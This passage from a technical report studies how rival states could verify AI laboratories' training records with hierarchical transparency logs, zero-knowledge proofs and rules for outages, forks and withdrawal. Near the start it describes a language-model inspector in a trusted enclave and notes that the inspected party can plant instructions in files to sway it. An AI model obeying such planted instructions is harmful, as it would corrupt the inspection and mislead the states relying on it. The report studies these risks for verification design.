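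An automated monitor would retain nothing after an inspection. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a language model that reads private files inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose manufacturer vouches for the code that runs there. The outside party may ask about 40 questions per session and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" as answers. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session leaks at most 80. In a test on the code behind 21 scientific papers, the system could tell the right code from the wrong code.

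Although 80 bits is very little for stealing a model, it is enough for Y to learn the exact size of one laboratory's log in a session. The size of a log with a billion entries is a 30-bit number, so Y could find it by asking about 30 times whether it was above or below a given value. The states would therefore have to agree on which questions are allowed, as well as how many. They would also have to trust the same chip manufacturer, and a rival may reject any processor it did not make itself. Rowstron also acknowledges that the inspected party can plant instructions in the files to influence the model, and relies on a signed transcript to expose this later.

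An ordinary program can check consistency proofs and report one bit per laboratory. A language model would be more useful for judging whether the records themselves make sense.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. With such proofs, X's agency could keep every laboratory checkpoint secret and still show that each one extends the last:

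```
Public:   state X's national root hashes at 09:20 and 09:30
Secret:   X1's checkpoints for 09:10 and 09:20, the consistency proof
          between them, and the hashes that place them in the national log
Claim:    both checkpoints are in X1's slots for those rounds,
          and the later log extends the earlier one
```

If the agency proved this in every round, it could not enter a second branch. Y would learn nothing about sizes and would have to trust the mathematics and the software instead of the agency or a monitor.

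Checking the claim takes about 100 hashes, or 200 SHA-256 compressions (runs of the hash function's inner step), so four laboratories need 800 compressions per round. In *Flock*, Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026) report proving 42,000 compressions a second on one core of an Apple laptop processor. At that rate, a round would take about 0.02 seconds to prove. *Transparent Dictionaries from Polynomial Commitments*, by Hafezi, Shirzad and colleagues, reports that an earlier system used 4,096 machines to make ten updates a second to a key directory.

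Older and more general software is slower but mostly fast enough. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 proof systems on an Apple M1. The fastest took 0.1 seconds to prove the hash of a 2,048-byte message, which requires 33 compressions, and the slowest took 35.6 seconds. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of compressions, a round of 800 would take between 2.5 seconds and 14 minutes, so only the slowest systems would miss the ten-minute deadline.

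Seven of the 15 systems, however, prove that a computation is correct without hiding its inputs. In *VEIL*, Dalal and Hemo describe a layer that adds secrecy to one family of fast systems. It increases proving time by 3%, checking time by 22% and proof size by 12%, but it is still a prototype. Only two of the 15, ProveKit and Ligetron, hide the inputs, resist quantum computers and reach the usual 128-bit security level. Ligetron would need about two minutes a round. Its proof for the 2,048-byte message is 7 megabytes, so one proof per round would add up to at least a gigabyte a day.

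Systems that depend on elliptic curves produce much smaller proofs, of about a kilobyte. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack one such system, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026). The weakness is in a curve called BN254, which several privacy services use for zero-knowledge proofs. *Assume it's cooked* (White) reports that the researchers did not explain the flaw or estimate the cost of an attack, but one of them saw a material chance that someone could empty a service holding about $491 million with a single forged proof. A state that could forge such proofs could use them to hide a fork.

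Hafezi and colleagues have built the most complete private directory. It hides which slot belongs to whom, and outside auditors learn only an upper bound on the directory's size and that each update is correct. For a billion entries, the audit proof is under 8 kilobytes, and an auditor can check it on a laptop in 35 milliseconds. The server needs 144 processor cores and over a terabyte of memory, though a directory of 16 laboratories would need far less. The system depends on elliptic curves and on a setup ceremony that is safe if at least one participant is honest. This suits rival states, because each can take part in the ceremony and rely on its own honesty.

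That directory proves that a laboratory keeps its slot, but not that the laboratory's new checkpoint extends its old one. Pusch, Ford and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Whom do you trust?* with a key directory that proves each update follows the directory's rules. They use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove the result of an ordinary program, and report that it outperformed custom-built proof circuits. An agency could write the consistency check as an ordinary program and prove its result the same way.

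The virtual machines are the weak point. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in machines already in production, all of which the developers have since fixed. In June 2026 the company Axiom reported another, which let it forge proofs of false statements and have the unmodified checking software accept them. No user lost money, because only approved parties could generate proofs on the affected network. An AI agreement would lack this protection, because the state under suspicion generates the proofs.

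Mathematical checking of the software helps, but so far covers only parts of it. In 2025, a team formally verified the core components of SP1, a leading machine, and Gunton has since described the known limits of that work and gaps found later.

Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore efficient enough for a national aggregator but not yet reliable enough to be its only safeguard. Daley adds that they can limit what an exchange reveals, but a government must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. For now, padded logs with published checkpoints give Y more certainty, because the check needs only ordinary hashes and signatures. If X insists on secrecy, it should combine zero-knowledge proofs with random openings and keep the old checkpoints. If someone later finds a flaw in the proof software, Y could demand the checkpoints behind any doubtful proof and repeat the comparison directly.

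## Delay, outages and withdrawal

State X's rivals have to wait for its laboratories' checkpoints whether it publishes them or keeps them secret. Each custodian signs on its own timetable, so the waits add up. Hof makes this point about cross-logging and adds that when several logs record a checkpoint, the wait is as long as the slowest log takes. In a mesh, one state that signed only once a day would therefore delay every inspectorate that required all the logs.

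### How the waits add up

In the running example, the longest wait falls on a record that X1 adds just after signing a checkpoint:

```
09:00  X1 signs a checkpoint, and the record just misses it
09:10  X1's next checkpoint covers the record
09:20  state X's checkpoint covers X1's 09:10 checkpoint
09:30  the root checkpoint covers state X's 09:20 checkpoint
```

If the record contradicts what X1 told another state, a monitor still has to read the new entries to detect this. A monitor that reads once an hour may have finished just before 09:30 and will not read again until 10:30, an hour and a half after X1 logged the record. In general, the longest wait is the sum of the three signing intervals and the monitor's reading interval.

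| Signing interval at each level | Longest wait for the root | Longest wait until an hourly monitor sees a fork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 73 hours |

The last row uses 24 hours, the conventional limit for a certificate log to add a new certificate after issuing a signed promise, or receipt, for it. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that these receipts saved certificate authorities from waiting for the log to add a certificate. Newer logs respond to a submission only once it is in the log, which takes slightly longer but removes the risk of a broken promise. Apple still allows 24 hours for logs of the old design but only one minute for logs of the new one.

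A one-minute interval would raise the example's traffic from 2,304 checkpoints a day to 23,040, or about 57 megabytes with quantum-resistant signatures. Two other drawbacks matter more. With five witnesses, each online 99% of the time, and four signatures required, inspectors would reject about ten root checkpoints a week instead of one. Rivals could also use unpadded log sizes to follow a laboratory's activity minute by minute. The gain would be small, because most of the wait comes from the monitor reading only once an hour. If the monitor read every ten minutes instead, it would detect a fork within 40 minutes, with no change to any log.

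People may take much longer to act on a problem than software takes to detect it. Chrome's monitor for certificate logs runs checks in near real time, but its engineers aim to respond within 24 hours, according to Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*. At the certificate authority DigiCert, alerts about its Nessie 2025 log began on 20 March 2025, but nobody acted on them until 31 March, by which time the log had lost entries. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, blames alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

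Monitors can also fall behind. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, Westerbaan (2025) reported reading 70 entries a second from a log when keeping up required about 120, with a backlog of about 100 million entries. A national log with four new entries every ten minutes would not cause this problem, but a laboratory log that included traffic hashes would, since it could grow by 1.3 million entries a second.

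### What has gone wrong with certificate logs

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal | Equivalent in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promised entry never appeared | 6 | 6 | An agency acknowledges X1's checkpoint but never enters it |
| Entries appeared after the deadline | 5 | 0 | An agency misses rounds and catches up |
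| The log was down for days | 5 | 3 | An outage at any level |
| The operator signed contradictory checkpoints | 4 | 4 | A fork |
| Lost data, a corrupted entry or an exposed key | 3 | 3 | The same |

Ayer traces all four cases of contradictory checkpoints to mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test log. In 2017 another botched a database recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to production storage, which ruined two logs. Contradictory checkpoints therefore prove that a custodian signed two histories, but not that it meant to deceive. Overload caused many of the other failures and is unlikely in a national log with 576 entries a day. Reused keys and failed recoveries could happen in a log of any size.

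Ayer's main advice is to return no receipt until the operator has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the entry. A discussion that began with O'Brien (2022), *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, shows the risk of issuing receipts earlier. DigiCert switched off the log on 4 January 2022. A week later it turned the log on again to look something up, and the log published 1,780 further entries, all dated 4 January. During that week, valid receipts existed for certificates that no monitor could read. Inspectors should therefore never accept an agency's signed promise in place of an inclusion proof.

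### Six-hour outages at each level

Inspectors can still check saved proofs whichever log fails, because checking requires only the proof, the public keys and a trusted root checkpoint. A failure does stop the supply of new proofs.

| Log that fails for six hours | How far a new record's proof reaches | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| X1's laboratory log | Nowhere | About 685,000 records |
| State X's national aggregator | X1's own checkpoint | 144 laboratory checkpoints |
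| Root log | State X's checkpoint | 108 national checkpoints |

The laboratory's backlog is the most dangerous, because X1 can rewrite those records until a checkpoint covers them. A spare machine can remove most of this risk. To continue a log of 168 million entries, it needs the signing key and at most 28 hashes that summarise the existing tree. It can then add new records and sign valid checkpoints while the old entries are offline. But two machines could then write to the same log, so X1 needs a lock that lets only one of them sign. Ayer recommends the lock in Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs, which also detects reused keys.

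Without a spare, X1 enters the records late. Each record carries the time of its event, but the first checkpoint after the outage covers them all and is the earliest proof that they existed. Inspectors should therefore audit these records more heavily, and can also compare them with the hashes that the gateway device sent abroad during the outage.

A dispute among certificate log operators shows why an agreement should define what these times mean. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, found entries whose timestamps implied that an operator had included them too late. The operator replied that it had issued no receipts for them. Ayer argued that signing a checkpoint over a dated entry is as binding as signing a receipt, since otherwise it would be very hard to prove backdating. Philippe Boneff replied that signing a checkpoint commits the operator to an entry's position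 but, as far as he could see, not to its timestamp. The states could settle this by agreeing to treat any time covered by a signed checkpoint as the custodian's own statement.

When the national aggregator fails, the laboratories keep signing checkpoints. If state X's agency signs nothing between 09:20 and 15:20 on 3 March, it misses 36 rounds from four laboratories. When it resumes, it should enter all 144 checkpoints in the fixed order, which brings the national log from 35,356 entries to 35,500. The international body checks that the log has grown by four entries for every missed round. X1's next checkpoint then takes position 35,501, as the timetable specifies.

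If the agency entered only the latest checkpoint from each laboratory, nobody could date that day's records more closely than six hours. Even if it entered all 144, X1 and the agency could collude to replace in the afternoon the checkpoints that X1 had signed in the morning. Laboratories could send copies directly to the international body, which would prevent this if the body entered them in temporary slots in the root log until the agency's versions arrived.

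Two operators restricted submissions to their logs while they cleared a backlog. In October 2016 high-volume customers flooded Google's Aviator log, and the delay before entries appeared rose from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours. Google closed one of the two submission routes for almost five hours (Hadfield, 2016, *Google Aviator incident under investigation*). Sectigo blocked submissions to its Sabre2025h1 log from 3 to 5 February 2025, but the log missed its deadline again on 26 March (discussion opened by DeBlasio, 2025, *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*). An agency could refuse checkpoints in the same way with little harm, because the laboratories keep their own copies.

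If the root log fails, or stops because a state with a veto won't sign, the 108 waiting national checkpoints stay with the agencies. In a mesh, the agencies have already entered them in each other's logs, so no state can change its own checkpoints. With only a root log, X could show Y and Z different national logs for six hours, until the body resumed work and compared the checkpoints. A year of the root log takes about 18 megabytes, so every state can store a copy and rebuild the log if the operator loses it. The rebuilt log must reproduce the last root hash that the witnesses signed.

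Some logs cannot recover from data corruption. In June 2021 a single bit flipped in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) explains that the operator had already signed a root hash that included the damaged value and could not construct an entry to match it, so the log had to close. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, survived because its signed tree was sound and its operator only had to correct the entries it was handing out, as Andrew Ayer pointed out at the time. A custodian should recompute the root hash on a second machine before signing, which takes less than a second for a log as small as the root log.

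The agreement also needs to limit outages, because a custodian can use one to hide something. Chrome requires certificate logs to be available 99% of the time, partly for this reason (Sleevi, 2016, *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*). That still allows 87 hours of downtime a year, and a laboratory could use it all in the week of an awkward event. It would be safer to limit the length of each outage and require an inspection if the limit is exceeded.

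### When a state withdraws

A state that withdraws in a crisis may stop answering, and for the first few hours this looks like an outage. If X stops answering at noon on 1 September, Y and Z keep everything X's agency had sent them, and their own logs show when they received it.

Maniatis and Baker designed timeline entanglement partly for this situation. A chain of hashes proves the order of events even if the service that made it no longer exists. They warn that such a proof is useless if nobody can interpret the surviving values or connect them to real dates. They suggest linking important events to several services' histories in advance, in the hope that one survives. Y and Z do this with every exchange, but they must also keep X's public keys and file formats.

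| What Y kept | What Y can establish without X |
|---|---|
| A record, its inclusion proof and X1's checkpoints | What the record contains and in which round X1 first committed to it |
| X1's checkpoints and consistency proofs | That X1 showed Y a single history, and how large its log was each round |
| Only X's national checkpoints | That X showed Y a single national log, but nothing about any laboratory |

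The first row holds even if Y obtained the record months after the event. Suppose that in June Y's inspectors received the record of the training run that began on 3 March, with a proof leading to a June checkpoint. The proof fixes the record's position in the log, say number 168,158,000. Y's copies of the checkpoints show that X1's log had about 168,150,000 entries at 09:00 on 3 March and 168,169,000 at 09:10. The consistency proofs show that the log only added entries after that, so the record was already in it at 09:10. In the 2002 design, Y might have needed X's help to place an event between two exchanges.

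X1's record gives the start as 09:04, but the exchanges establish only that X committed to the record between 09:10 and 09:30, and Y cannot narrow that window after X has left. Records from a six-hour outage keep a window of at least six hours.

Y also loses the ability to audit. It holds hashes of about 660 million records that X1 made between January and August but can read only those that X1 opened. The hashes become useful again if a defector or a new government produces the originals. X1 could make that more likely by regularly depositing an encrypted copy of its log in a neutral country. X would keep the key, but it could no longer claim to have lost the records. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a suitable format. It splits a log into compressed files that each carry the checkpoint and can be verified alone. A certificate log of 91 million entries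 took up 61 gibibytes in this format.

A planned withdrawal can leave a cleaner record. When Google retired Aviator, it stopped accepting entries on 29 November 2016 but kept signing for another 24 hours so that every promised entry could appear. According to the timetable Paul (2016) posted, it would then announce the final checkpoint. X's laboratories could similarly stop adding records 30 minutes before the last root checkpoint. Sleevi notes that whoever holds a frozen log's signing key could still sign backdated statements, so Y and Z should reject anything that does not lead to the final checkpoint.

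The other states need time to copy whatever X will share. When DigiCert was shutting down old logs in June 2026, Valsorda estimated that copying the entries would take about a week, and DigiCert promised to allow more time in future (discussion including Roos, 2026, *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*).

### Resuming after a proven fork

Sleevi calls a split view in a certificate log unforgivable, but not a single missed deadline. Browser makers can abandon a forked log because other logs do the same job. An AI agreement cannot abandon X1's log in the same way, because nobody else recorded X1's training runs.

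If state X's agency refused branch B when X1 submitted it, branch A can continue. The agency records the refused checkpoint alongside branch A, and X1 changes its signing key in case a thief signed branch B. If inspectors have relied on both branches, neither should continue. Choosing A would remove the training run from the official history, as X1 wanted, while choosing B would mean that Y's proofs of the maintenance shutdown lead to a log that nobody maintains.

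X1 should close both branches, hand over complete copies for inspection and open a new log with a new key. The new log's first entry should contain the last checkpoint the branches share, at 1,000 entries, and each branch's final checkpoint. The agency puts the same three checkpoints in X1's next slot, marked as a break, and then enters the new log's first checkpoint. Monitors then know why no consistency proof spans the break. The first 1,000 entries remain undisputed, and everything after them counts as a claim that inspectors still have to examine.

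A fork in the national log needs the same treatment, but X's laboratories may not be at fault. They use their own copies to resubmit their checkpoints from after the split, and the new national log records them in the original order. After a fork at the root, the agencies resubmit their national checkpoints in the same way.

The states also have to choose a cutoff for trusting signatures from the old key. In May 2020 attackers may have obtained the signing key of a DigiCert log. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) says that Chrome treats accidents and deliberate misbehaviour alike because it cannot distinguish them. Chrome continued to count receipts dated up to 4 May, when DigiCert froze the log, although the key might have been exposed on 2 May. An earlier cutoff would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, because Chrome also required a receipt from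 another log in good standing. X1 has no such second log, so the agreement should trust only checkpoints that a rival's log already held before the key could have leaked.

In the discussion of DigiCert's failures, Chrome's Joe DeBlasio estimated that checking and distributing a new certificate log takes around 100 days. DigiCert had warned on 1 April 2025 that another of its logs, Yeti 2025, might fail as it grew. By 9 July the log had unrecoverable errors and Chrome was retiring it (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). States could avoid such a delay in replacing a log by registering a standby key for every log in advance, with witnesses who will sign its first checkpoint.

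### Moving a laboratory to another aggregator

A laboratory needs a new aggregator if a company in another state buys it or its own government replaces the agency. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, followed a useful order when it replaced its old logs. Aas reports that it postponed freezing them so that browsers would fully trust the new ones first.

If X1 moves from state X to state Y, the transfer could run as follows:

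1. Both agencies enter a notice that names X1, its current key and the round in which responsibility will change.
2. Y's agency obtains X1's latest checkpoint from X's national log, with an inclusion proof up to the root, and stores it as the starting point for its own checks.
3. For a day, X1 submits every checkpoint to both agencies, and the international body compares the two copies.
4. X's agency enters a closing notice in X1's slot, and Y's agency becomes solely responsible.

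X1 keeps the same log throughout, so its old proofs still lead through X's national log and its new ones through Y's. Without the second step, Y's agency would accept whatever X1 first sent it, and X1 could start again with a rewritten history. During the overlap, X1 has two slots per round and could put a different branch of its log in each, so the international body must compare them before admitting either. If X refuses to cooperate, Y's agency can get X1's last checkpoint from the receipts X1 holds or from copies other states made.

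The old aggregator should stay readable until every state has confirmed the change. In January 2026 Valsorda closed a certificate log whose certificates had all expired and took it offline while Chrome still listed it as usable. Ayer objected that monitors would raise false alarms, and Valsorda restored read access within hours (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Chrome's engineers had not told operators when a log could safely close. An agreement could prevent this confusion by requiring the closing date to be recorded in the root log.
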